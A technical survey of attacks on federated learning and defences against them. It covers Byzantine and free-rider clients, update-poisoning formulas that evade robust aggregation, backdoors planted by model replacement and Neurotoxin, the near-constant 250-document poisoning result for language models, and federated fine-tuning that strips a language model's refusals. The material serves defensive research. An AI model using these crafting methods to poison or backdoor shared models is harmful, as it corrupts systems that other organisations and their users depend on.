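# Security of federated learning in data centres, across sites and in vehicles

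## How federated learning works and where an attacker can stand

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with their owners. The owners, or the machines that hold their data, are called clients. They can be phones, hospitals, vehicles or sometimes whole data centres. A server sends the clients the current version of the shared model, called the global model. Each client trains it a little further on its own data and sends back an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new global model and repeats the process. Google trains features of its Gboard phone keyboard this way, and hospitals and banks have adopted the method more slowly, for medical imaging and fraud detection.

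In federated learning, clients keep their raw data, so unlike in ordinary training, nobody at the server can inspect the examples behind an update. A client can send a false update, or one that plants hidden behaviour in the model, and the server can judge it only by the numbers in the update. Updates also carry traces of the data that produced them, which a dishonest server could use to learn about honest clients' data.

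### One round of federated averaging

The name and the standard algorithm both come from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging, which they presented at a conference in 2017. Earlier researchers had also averaged separately trained models, but inside a single cluster of at most 16 machines and without the lopsided data that phones hold. A later survey, by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, breaks one round into five steps:

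1. The server picks some of the clients that are available. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. These clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually for several steps of gradient descent, and sends its update to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples.
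5. The server adds the average to the global model.

In symbols, with w for the model's parameters and t for the number of the round:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total over all clients in the round. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' whole models instead of their updates, which gives the same result because the weights nₖ/n add up to one.

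The weights follow from the aim of minimising the average loss (a measure of the model's error) over all examples on all clients. If every client took part and made just one gradient step on all its data, the formula would reproduce ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Federated averaging lets each client take many steps before it reports, which makes it practical on slow connections. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one step per round.

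There is no mathematical guarantee that averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks produces a good network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated averaging provides this common start because all clients begin each round from the same global model.

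An average is also easy to distort. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and for some parameter they send changes of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.05. If the smallest client sends −10 instead of 0.2, the average becomes −0.97. The aggregation rule is the function that turns the updates into one change to the global model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule that is a linear combination of the updates, including the average, tolerates even one client that may send anything. Weighted averaging also relies on each client to report nₖ truthfully, since the server cannot count examples it never receives.

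### Many phones or a few organisations

The damage one bad client can do depends on how many other clients there are and how often each takes part. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, and Avent and colleagues put the number of clients between a million and ten billion. The server picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, which is at most 0.5 per cent and usually far less. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. The server does not address phones by any identifier, and 5 per cent or more of the chosen devices drop out before the round ends. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems of this kind at Google, Apple and Meta. Each company runs the service for its own users, and the clients have no contracts with one another.

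Cross-silo federated learning joins roughly 2 to 100 organisations or data centres. The server can identify each member, almost all are available all the time, and each can take part in every round. Some are business competitors. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who build, study or use such systems. They list legal contracts and a central coordinator as the means of establishing trust among members. They found that adoption was still limited, and one developer of a federated platform told them that the main obstacles were more often organisational or contractual than technical.

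As long as updates stay within a normal size, one phone among thousands barely moves the average, whereas one hospital out of ten has about a tenth of the weight in every round. A hospital has also signed a contract, and its partners know who it is and can hold it accountable. Researchers disagree about how many hostile clients a real federation should expect.

A data centre can have several roles in federated learning. When phones train a keyboard model, the server is software in the company's data centre. A data centre can also be one client among several, such as when the law stops a company from moving its data between regions. Low-communication methods for training one language model at several sites have much the same structure. Inside a single data centre, the individual machines can act as the clients, each computing updates for a central server to average. Avent and colleagues do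 not count this last case as federated learning, because the machines share a store of data that the operator can shuffle and balance. The distinction matters less for an attacker, since a hijacked machine can falsify its update just as a hijacked phone can.

### Honest clients with different data

Shuffling also helps security because it gives machines similar data, so their honest updates are similar and a false one stands out. Clients in a federation usually have differently distributed data, which is called heterogeneity. Formally, the examples at client i, pairs of an input x and a label y, follow a distribution Pᵢ(x, y) that differs from Pⱼ(x, y) at client j. Avent and colleagues give the example of photographs of parked cars, which in winter show snow in some parts of the United States and not in others. Clients in a snowy state and a warm one attach the same label to different-looking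 pictures, so their honest updates move the model in different directions.

An unusual honest client and a careful attacker can be hard to tell apart from their updates alone. A rule that rejects unusual updates may discard what an honest client learned from driving in snow, while a rule loose enough to keep such updates leaves an attacker some room. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) accordingly list heterogeneity among the factors that make poisoning worse in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers. Laboratory results on heterogeneity call for some caution. Avent and colleagues observed in 2019 that most experiments created it artificially by dividing an existing dataset by label, whereas real federations probably mix several kinds of difference, including large gaps in how much data each client has.

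### What attackers want and where they work

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy unchanged and makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen, for example by labelling green cars as birds. Other attackers try to reconstruct a client's training examples or find out whether a particular record was among them. A free-rider wants the finished model without contributing to it.

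An attacker's position limits which of these aims they can pursue. Avent and colleagues list the powers of clients, servers and outsiders, as does the more recent *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds software suppliers.

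| Position | What the attacker controls or can read | Aims within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own data, training and update; every global model it receives | Lower accuracy, plant a backdoor, infer other clients' data from the global model, take the model without contributing |
| Server | The global model and the aggregation rule; every client's update, unless a cryptographic protocol (secure aggregation) hides all but their sum | Extract data, lower accuracy, plant a backdoor |
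| Network | Messages between clients and server, if they travel without encryption | Extract data, copy the model, alter updates on the way |
| Software supplier | Training code, third-party libraries, random number generators | Lower accuracy, plant a backdoor |
| Hardware | Data in transit between the components of a machine | Extract data, copy the model |
| Insider | Whatever the job gives access to, from successive versions of the model to full control of the server | Extract data; with control of the server, all the server's aims |

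A hostile client can corrupt the model by data poisoning, in which it alters its training examples and then trains normally, or by model poisoning, in which it fabricates or alters the update itself. *STAIN-FL* (2026) considers an attacker who can do both. Several agencies jointly train a model to detect unusual events in surveillance video, and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker can relabel that agency's footage, change its training settings and send a malicious update. The server is honest and receives only the updates.

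The most pessimistic assumption is a Byzantine client, which may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from distributed computing. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that a faulty processor that sends inconsistent information to the others can defeat any traditional three-processor algorithm, and that in general it takes 3n + 1 processors to tolerate n such faults. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, recast the problem as one of generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a decision. Blanchard and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to machine learning, as did Chen, Su and Xu (2017) in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which names Google's federated learning as an example and assumes that the faulty machines know everything about the system.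 When one server combines the updates, the difficulty is the content of each message rather than conflicting messages to different recipients. A defence that holds against Byzantine clients also holds against the same number of weaker attackers or broken machines.

Unlike most attackers, free-riders want the model to turn out well. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) describes how they fake their updates. The crudest method is to send random numbers. A better one is to subtract the previous global model from the current one and return the difference, which resembles a real update because it is the change from the round before. Several free-riders who did this would send identical updates, so they add a little noise. If there were too many free-riders, the model would never improve.

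Researchers distinguish an honest-but-curious server operator, who follows the protocol but studies whatever arrives, from a malicious one, who departs from it. Studying the updates is enough to do harm. Daly and colleagues warn that a service provider with access to individual updates could infer private details about the people behind them. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes a malicious server that sends out altered parameters. The clients load these without checking, and their updates then allow the attacker to reconstruct training data, an attack known as gradient inversion. Whoever controls the server can also rewrite the global model, and Avent and colleagues point out that such an attacker can easily lower its accuracy or plant a backdoor. Raj P V and colleagues therefore define the server's role too narrowly when they match attacks to roles, because they list only attacks on data for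 it.

The remaining positions are in the hardware and software that training depends on. *DIST-FL* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the server's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. This attacker cannot read the memory of aggregation code running in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area, but can still pause the code, replay old messages to it or give it an outdated copy of its saved data. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) adds bus snooping, or reading data from the connections between components. As for suppliers, Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that manipulates the randomness used in training to lower the model's accuracy on classes the attacker chooses.

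### Attacks during training and attacks on the finished model

Poisoning happens during training, but another family of attacks targets the model once it is in use and needs no access to training. The attacker makes an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the model gets wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision models mistook for speed limit signs. Even a model trained only by honest clients is vulnerable to these attacks.

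Attacks during training and attacks on the finished model call for different defences. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule designed to stay close to the honest clients' average when some updates are false. It acts on updates at the server during training, so it does not protect the finished model from altered inputs, such as a doctored stop sign seen by a vehicle's camera. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, so that the finished model resists such inputs. It does not limit what a client may send to the server. Privacy attacks can come at either stage, since a server can study updates during training and anyone who can query the finished model can test whether a record was in its training data. Neither robust aggregation nor adversarial training is meant to stop privacy attacks.

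Backdoors involve both stages. In the usual kind, the attacker poisons the training and then, once the model is in use, supplies an input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture. Avent and colleagues also describe semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of the world. If a model has learned to label every green car as a bird, any green car will set off the error without further action by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, but semantic backdoors don't require control of the test data.

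## How a malicious client corrupts the shared model

Suppose five clients of equal weight are training a single parameter. Four are honest and send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth sends −20. The average of all five is −3.16, so the parameter moves about three times as far as it would have with the honest clients alone, and in the opposite direction.

The attacker can also decide where the average lands. The honest updates add up to 4.2, so to force the average to any value v the attacker sends

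5v − 4.2

If the honest updates sum to 4.2, for example, an attacker who sends −4.2 makes the average zero, and the parameter doesn't change. The attacker usually can't see the other updates, but a rough estimate is enough because averaging over five clients divides the error by five. An attacker who estimates the honest sum at 4.0 misses the target average by only 0.04. The same calculation works for every parameter, so one client can set the whole model.

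A false update of this size is easy to spot, especially in a large federation. To move the average to v, an attacker with a share p of the total weight must send (v − (1 − p)h)/p, where h is the honest clients' average. With five clients, the attacker had to send −20 to move the average to −3.16. With 1,000 clients, the attacker would have to send about −4,200, while honest updates are near 1. A server can weaken this attack by capping the size of every update, so most later attacks use false updates of ordinary size.

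### Hiding within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can hide in the natural spread of honest updates. Their attacker controls several clients. For each parameter, the attacker works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of what these clients would honestly have sent, and then has all of them send

μ + zσ

with a small z. The estimate is good only if the attacker's clients have data like everyone else's, as they would in a data centre that shuffles its training data.

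The attacker wants the largest z that still leaves a few honest clients farther from the mean than the false value. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are hostile and the server uses the median instead of the average. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients beyond the false value for that value to become the median. Two out of 50 is 4 per cent, and about 4 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker sets z to 1.75.

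An attacker can corrupt the model by shifting every parameter by one standard deviation at once, although the same shift in a single parameter has no noticeable effect. A server that compares distances between updates can miss this attack. Suppose the honest updates scatter independently around the mean in each of d parameters, with standard deviation σ. Two honest updates typically lie σ√(2d) apart. A false update that shifts each parameter by z standard deviations lies about σ√((1 + z²)d) from an honest one, which is the same distance when z = 1. The attacker's clients also send identical updates, at distance zero from one another, so Krum, a rule that keeps the one update closest to its neighbours, will tend to choose theirs. When a server averages several updates, the honest deviations largely cancel, but the attacker's do not because they all point the same way.

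Baruch and colleagues first measured how much accuracy a model loses when the parameters of every client are shifted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, a shift of a full standard deviation cut it from 96.1 to 82.4 per cent. They then made 20 per cent of the clients malicious and shifted only their parameters, by one standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the model lost 28 per cent of its original accuracy under the plain average, 66 per cent under Krum, and 45 per cent under the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging.

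Plain averaging, which fails completely against −20, did best here because it dilutes the shift. If 24 per cent of clients move a parameter by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because an attacker with several clients can use one for the crude attack and the rest for the hidden one, as Baruch and colleagues point out.

A false update does most harm when it points against the direction of learning. Gradient descent lowers the loss only if the combined gradient has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point broadly the same way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) showed that the guarantees for robust aggregation rules did not ensure this, because they limited only the distance between the server's result and the mean of the honest clients' gradients. Near the end of training,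 the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random variation among honest clients remains, so the result can be within the permitted distance and still point against the true gradient.

The smallest example from Xie and colleagues has three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two hostile clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so a model updated with the median moves in the wrong direction. The size of the false values makes no difference as long as they lie below all the honest ones. Xie and colleagues proved that with 12 hostile clients out of 25, an attacker can reverse the median once the true gradient falls below about 0.29 standard deviations in every parameter. Against Krum, a reversed gradient works better if it is also small, because it then lies close to many honest ones.

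*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) puts this attack and the one by Baruch and colleagues into a common form. Every hostile client sends

ḡ + ζa

where ḡ is an estimate of the honest mean gradient, a is a harmful direction and ζ sets the strength. For the hidden shift, a is the standard deviation of each parameter with a minus sign. For inner-product manipulation, a is −ḡ, so the clients send (1 − ζ)ḡ. With ζ = 1.1, the value used in that paper's experiments, they send the honest gradient reversed and shrunk to a tenth. If a fifth of the clients do this, the plain average is still 78 per cent of the honest one, and training merely slows. To reverse a plain average they would need ζ above 5. Krum has no such dilution, because it may pick the reversed gradient outright. The demonstrations by Xie and colleagues used 11 or 12 hostile clients out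 of 25, which is about the most these rules could ever tolerate, so they establish that the attack is possible and say little about what a smaller group could do.

Fewer hostile clients are enough when the attacker knows which rule the server uses. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, first work out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, and record this as a vector s of +1s and −1s. They then choose the hostile clients' models to maximise

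sᵀ(w − w′)

where w is the global model that would have resulted without the attack and w′ is the one that results with it. Against the trimmed mean, the best choice is simple. If the honest clients would raise a parameter, every hostile client sends a value just below the lowest honest one. The server cuts equal numbers of values from the top and the bottom. The low values it removes are the attacker's, but the high ones are honest, and the average of the rest sinks. Against Krum, the attacker takes the largest step backwards that Krum will still select, and the other hostile clients send near-copies so that the false model has close neighbours.

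Fang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile and able to see only their own data. On MNIST, the error rate of a neural network rose from 11 to 75 per cent under Krum, from 6 to 28 per cent under the median and from 6 to 14 per cent under the trimmed mean. The error rate hardly changed when the hostile clients instead sent random values drawn from the distribution of honest values, so nearly all of the damage comes from choosing the direction.

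An attacker who does not know the rule needs a limit that almost any rule would accept. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, use the greatest distance between two honest updates. Their Min-Max attack starts from the honest average, moves in a harmful direction such as straight backwards, and stops at the last point where

maxᵢ ‖g′ − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Here g′ is the false update and the gᵢ are the honest ones. With a single parameter, this leaves the attacker almost no freedom. For updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the widest gap is 0.3, and any number within 0.3 of all four lies between 0.9 and 1.2. With a million parameters, by the earlier calculation, the attacker can move about as far from the average as a typical honest client is. Late in training, that distance can exceed the length of the average, so the false update can point in the opposite direction.

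In a test on CIFAR-10, 20 per cent of the 50 clients were hostile and knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest clients' updates. The Min-Max attack lowered the model's accuracy by 38.7 percentage points under the trimmed mean and 34.1 under the median, roughly twice the losses from the attack by Baruch and colleagues. Losses on MNIST were again smaller, at 8.9 and 3.4 points. The attack also depends on hostile clients taking part regularly. When the server picked only 10 of the 50 clients in each round, the loss on CIFAR-10 under the trimmed mean fell from 38.7 to 6.5 points, because many rounds then included few or no hostile clients.

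### Small biases that add up over rounds

In the attacks so far, hostile clients plan one round at a time, but the final model is the starting model plus the sum of every round's change. Suppose hostile clients shift a parameter by only 0.01 per round. After 1,000 rounds, the total shift is 10 if they always push the same way, but typically about 0.3 if the direction varies at random, because the pushes mostly cancel. Honest clients will partly pull the model back in either case, but a steady push is much harder to undo.

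Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect because their false updates changed direction between rounds. They ran the attack by Fang and colleagues on MNIST against the trimmed mean and measured how many signs in the false updates flipped from one round to the next. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10 per cent flipped each time and the model's error rate was high. Later the share passed 40 per cent, and the model recovered. The share rose because the attack always opposes the current direction of honest training, which changes often once the model is nearly trained.

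In PoisonedFL, an attack presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, the attacker picks a random sign for each parameter's update at the start and never changes it. The attacker doesn't need to know which direction is harmful, because a network pushed far enough in a random direction ends up predicting no better than chance. The updates must also be of a believable size, which the attacker works out from the global model. The attacker subtracts an estimate of their own contribution from the model's last change, which leaves an estimate of how strongly honest clients are changing each parameter.

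The attacker can also use the global model to check whether the attack is getting past the server's defence. If the server has been filtering out the false updates, the signs of the model's recent changes should match the attacker's in about half of the parameters, as they would by chance. A clearly larger share means the attack is working. Otherwise the attacker sends smaller updates and checks again, and can therefore adapt to a defence without knowing what it is.

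Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. They tested the attack on five datasets, using eight defences and the plain average on each. The attack raised the error rate by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did little better than guessing. Because a fixed pattern of signs could reveal the attack, they built a detector for it, but the attacker could evade it by flipping a small share of the signs at random in each round.

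The attack's weak point is its use of 240 fake clients. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker could simulate phones on a laptop, which is plausible for an open service but less so for one that checks its devices. Fake clients would not work in a federation of hospitals that know each other.

### Attackers that never communicate

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes a different assumption made by most of the attacks above, that hostile clients pool what they know and agree on a false update. In a federation of a million phones, a 20 per cent share would mean coordinating 200,000 devices through some central point that investigators could find. In the paper's scenario, malware infects phones and works on each one without contacting the others. It can read that phone's data and the global models the phone receives.

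Each infected client first computes its honest update u. It then sends

u′ = u − c · u / ‖u‖

which moves the update backwards by a distance c. The difficulty is to choose c without seeing any other client's update. XFED estimates it from the history of the global model, on the reasoning that the model's steps from round to round are about as large as the differences between honest clients. For each parameter, the malware takes the median of all past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is c. Medians keep a few wild rounds from spoiling the estimate.

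The attackers do not need to communicate with each other because honest clients' updates are largely similar. If each attacker reverses its own update, the reversed updates are similar too. Most of the experiments gave every client similar data, which makes their updates more alike than they would be among very different organisations, but the attack also worked well in tests with more varied data.

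Mouri and colleagues used six datasets: MNIST, the similar EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, shopping records and motion-sensor readings. They tested nine defences and report that XFED bypassed eight. The table gives their MNIST results for the version of XFED described above, with 20 per cent of clients hostile.

| Server's rule or defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost to XFED | Points lost to Min-Max | Points lost to PoisonedFL |
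|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0 | 81.4 | 17.7 | 83.6 |
| Median | 94.6 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Clipped clustering | 94.1 | 80.1 | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| SignGuard | 95.3 | 81.2 | 25.2 | 6.9 |
| FreqFed | 94.3 | 80.9 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| FoolsGold | 94.8 | 36.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| FLAME | 93.3 | 79.2 | 34.1 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

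The defences that XFED bypassed failed to very different degrees. Four of the newer ones left the model close to guessing, whereas the median and Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's method, limited the drop in accuracy to about 12 points. The older rules did worse on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, where XFED lowered accuracy by 51.2 points under the trimmed mean and 26.1 under the median. FLTrust, the only defence that XFED never bypassed, compares each update with one that the server computes on its own small, clean dataset.

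PoisonedFL does much worse in this table than in its designers' tests. Some of the experiments by Mouri and colleagues lasted only about 250 rounds, which may be too few for an attack whose effect builds up over many rounds. At the least, the ranking of attacks depends heavily on the set-up, and a defence that withstands one attack may fail against another.

The XFED attack broke five defences on MNIST (clipped clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold, FLAME and FreqFed) with 5 per cent of clients hostile. In a simulation of 50,000 clients, with 500 taking part in each round, it lowered the model's accuracy by 14.4 points under median aggregation and 68.0 points under FLAME. A fifth of the clients in that simulation were hostile, so an attacker would have to infect 10,000 devices, although XFED doesn't require them to coordinate.

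### Backdoors

An untargeted attack gives itself away, since the operator of a failing model will look for the cause. A backdoor leaves the model useful. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, planted one with the same arithmetic as in the five-client example, applied to a whole model. The attacker trains a copy of the global model on ordinary examples mixed with backdoored ones, until it does well on both. Call this copy w*. The server adds up the updates it receives and multiplies the sum by η/n, where n is the total number of clients and η is a step size that the server sets. To turn the next global model into w*, the attacker sends approximately

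γ(w* − wₜ), with γ = n/η

The scaling factor γ cancels the server's multiplication. For an exact solution, the attacker would also subtract that round's honest updates, as with the 4.2 before. Late in training, the attacker can ignore these updates because they are small and largely cancel each other out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called the method model replacement and showed that one hostile client could install a working backdoor by taking part in a single round.

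With 100 clients and a step size of 1, the attacker's update is 100 times as long as the difference between the two models, so a cap on update size stops this version too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also trained w* with a penalty for deviating from what the server would classify as normal. Baruch and colleagues combined such a penalty with their own hidden shift. Their attacker minimises a weighted sum of the error on the backdoored examples and the distance from the honest clients' mean, then clips every parameter to within zσ of that mean.

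The experiments used 51 clients, 12 of them hostile, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of a picture. On MNIST, at least 99.9 per cent of pictures with the square received the attacker's label under Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, a combination of the two. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81 to 95 per cent of pictures, but accuracy fell from 59.6 per cent to between 51.9 and 55.6 per cent. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. The plain average again diluted the attack, and the backdoor worked on only 7.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures. With a stronger attack setting on MNIST, the backdoor worked on 100 per cent of pictures under the plain average too.

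Backdoors fade after the attacker stops taking part, because honest clients keep training and their updates gradually overwrite the parameters that carry the backdoor. Researchers have found two ways to slow this down.

A malicious client can plant a backdoor on inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. For example, in *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) taught an image model to label aeroplanes in one airline's colours as trucks. Honest clients have almost no such pictures in their data, so their training does little to correct the mistake, and ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal it. The drawback for the attacker is that such inputs are also rare in use, so the backdoor matters only if those few cases are valuable or dangerous.

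The other way is to put the backdoor in parameters that honest clients barely change. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. In any period of training, honest updates change some parameters a great deal and others hardly at all. The attacker uses recent changes in the global model to identify the parameters that change most, and keeps the false update out of those. Later honest updates then mostly change other parameters than the ones holding the backdoor. Across ten language and image tasks, this roughly doubled how long existing backdoors lasted. The method relies on honest clients continuing to change the same parameters. If their data changed substantially, their updates could start to change the backdoored parameters more, and the backdoor would disappear sooner.

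### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning requires less access than sending false updates, since anyone who can influence what a client records can attempt it. It also gives the attacker less control, because a poisoned update is still a real gradient of the loss on some set of examples, and the attacker cannot directly set it to a chosen value such as −20.

The simplest form of attack is label flipping, in which the attacker gives examples the wrong labels. Fang and colleagues found it weak on MNIST, where it left the error rate at 10 per cent under Krum and raised it from 6 to 7 per cent under the trimmed mean. It did more damage on harder data. On images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, it raised the error rate under the trimmed mean from 17 to 37 per cent, while the attack designed by Fang and colleagues raised it to 69 per cent.

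For a long time, results like these suggested that poisoned data are much less dangerous than false updates. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2025) showed that poisoned data can be just as dangerous. Its attack searches for training examples that produce a gradient close to the harmful one an attacker would like to send. The search adapts gradient inversion, which is normally used to reconstruct private examples from honest clients' gradients. With as little as 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack made neural networks no more accurate than guessing.

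That was a worst case, with an attacker who could follow the model through training and tailor the poison to it. In federated learning, a malicious client already has part of this access, because the server sends each client the current model. But the client usually takes many training steps before it reports an update, and the poison has to steer all of them. The result doesn't establish that one client among many could do the same, especially against a server that filters updates. The result matters most for systems that try to prevent false updates by proving that every client ran the correct training code. Such a proof doesn't cover the examples the code read, and correct code running on tailored examples can produce a harmful update.

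Contrary to another earlier assumption, larger datasets may not be safer, because an attacker can need about the same number of poisoned documents rather than the same share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

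These were ordinary training runs on pooled data, and how far the number applies to federated training depends on how the clients train. In the special case where every client takes a single step per round and federated averaging reproduces training on pooled data, 250 documents held by one client would have the same effect as 250 scattered among all of them. In practice, clients take many steps, only some of them take part in each round, and the server may limit or discard unusual updates. Any of these differences could raise or lower the number, and Souly and colleagues did not test which. Their experiments do suggest that a client's poisoned documents may be numerous enough to matter even if they make up a tiny part of all the text in a federation.

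The backdoor also only made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to learn and to verify. A more elaborate behaviour might take more examples.

### Planted behaviour in federated fine-tuning

Organisations that want to improve a language model together usually fine-tune a capable existing model rather than train one from scratch. They often change only a small number of added or selected parameters. An attacker then has fewer parameters to work with, but a few examples can redirect abilities the model already has.

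*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a language model that several clients fine-tune together. Honest clients train the model on helpful and harmless answers. Hostile clients follow the same procedure and send the updates it produces, but they train on automatically generated examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. The attack cut the rate at which the finished model responded safely by as much as 70 per cent, and existing defences recovered at most 4 percentage points. The defences probably fail partly because both groups teach the model to follow instructions and differ only in which ones it should refuse, so their updates look much alike.

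This attack changes the model's behaviour for everyone and needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense. It is more relevant to federated fine-tuning than the 250-document result because the server averaged the hostile updates with honest ones. However, it assumes that hostile clients make up a substantial part of a small federation.

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, measured how a backdoor's success rate grows with the number of hostile clients, using a small image model that recognises sketches. Ten clients fine-tuned only the last layer, which holds 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters. Hostile clients trained on pictures with a small trigger pattern and the wrong label. The backdoor worked on 21.9 per cent of test pictures with three hostile clients, 31.3 per cent with five, and only 54.7 per cent with all ten. Accuracy on clean pictures never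 fell by more than 0.8 percentage points.

The frozen part of the network probably explains the ceiling. It turns each picture into a fixed set of features, and if those features barely reflect the trigger, the last layer has little to learn from. Methods that adjust parameters throughout a language model would not have this limit, so the low figures don't suggest that language models would resist the attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis also found that an attack's strength correlated more closely with the amount of poisoned data contributing to the average than with the number of hostile clients. Label flipping, for instance, had little effect until the attacker relabelled most of the examples in the targeted class.

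For language models, Ye and colleagues had more success repairing the finished model than filtering updates. After the federated rounds end, the server generates examples of safe behaviour and fine-tunes the global model on them. This raised the rate of safe responses by up to 69 percentage points without identifying the malicious clients. The repair works for behaviour that the server's operator knows to look for, but the operator does not know what to look for when a backdoor has a secret trigger.

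## Aggregation rules that resist false updates

Robust aggregation has to approximate the honest clients' average with no information about which clients are honest. For the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20, most robust rules get within 0.05 of the honest average, 1.05, so this is an easy case. The rules differ much more when a model has millions of parameters and the false updates are similar in size to honest ones.

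### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for each parameter and keeps the middle one. For the five updates it returns 1.0, and it would still do so if the attacker sent −20 million. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes −20 and 1.2, and the average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is again 1.0. Choosing how many values to drop requires an upper limit on the number of hostile clients.

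Both results are slightly below 1.05 because the false value is the lowest and shifts the middle down. This shift grows with the number of attackers. If 9 of 25 clients send very low values, the median, which is the 13th value from the bottom, is the fourth lowest of the 16 honest ones. If honest values are normally distributed, that is about three quarters of a standard deviation below their mean. An attacker who does this in every parameter gets a shift similar to the hidden one that Baruch and colleagues designed, without estimating anything.

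Yin, Chen and colleagues worked out how large the error can become in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). With n clients, N training examples per client and a share α of Byzantine clients, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

α/√N + 1/√(nN)

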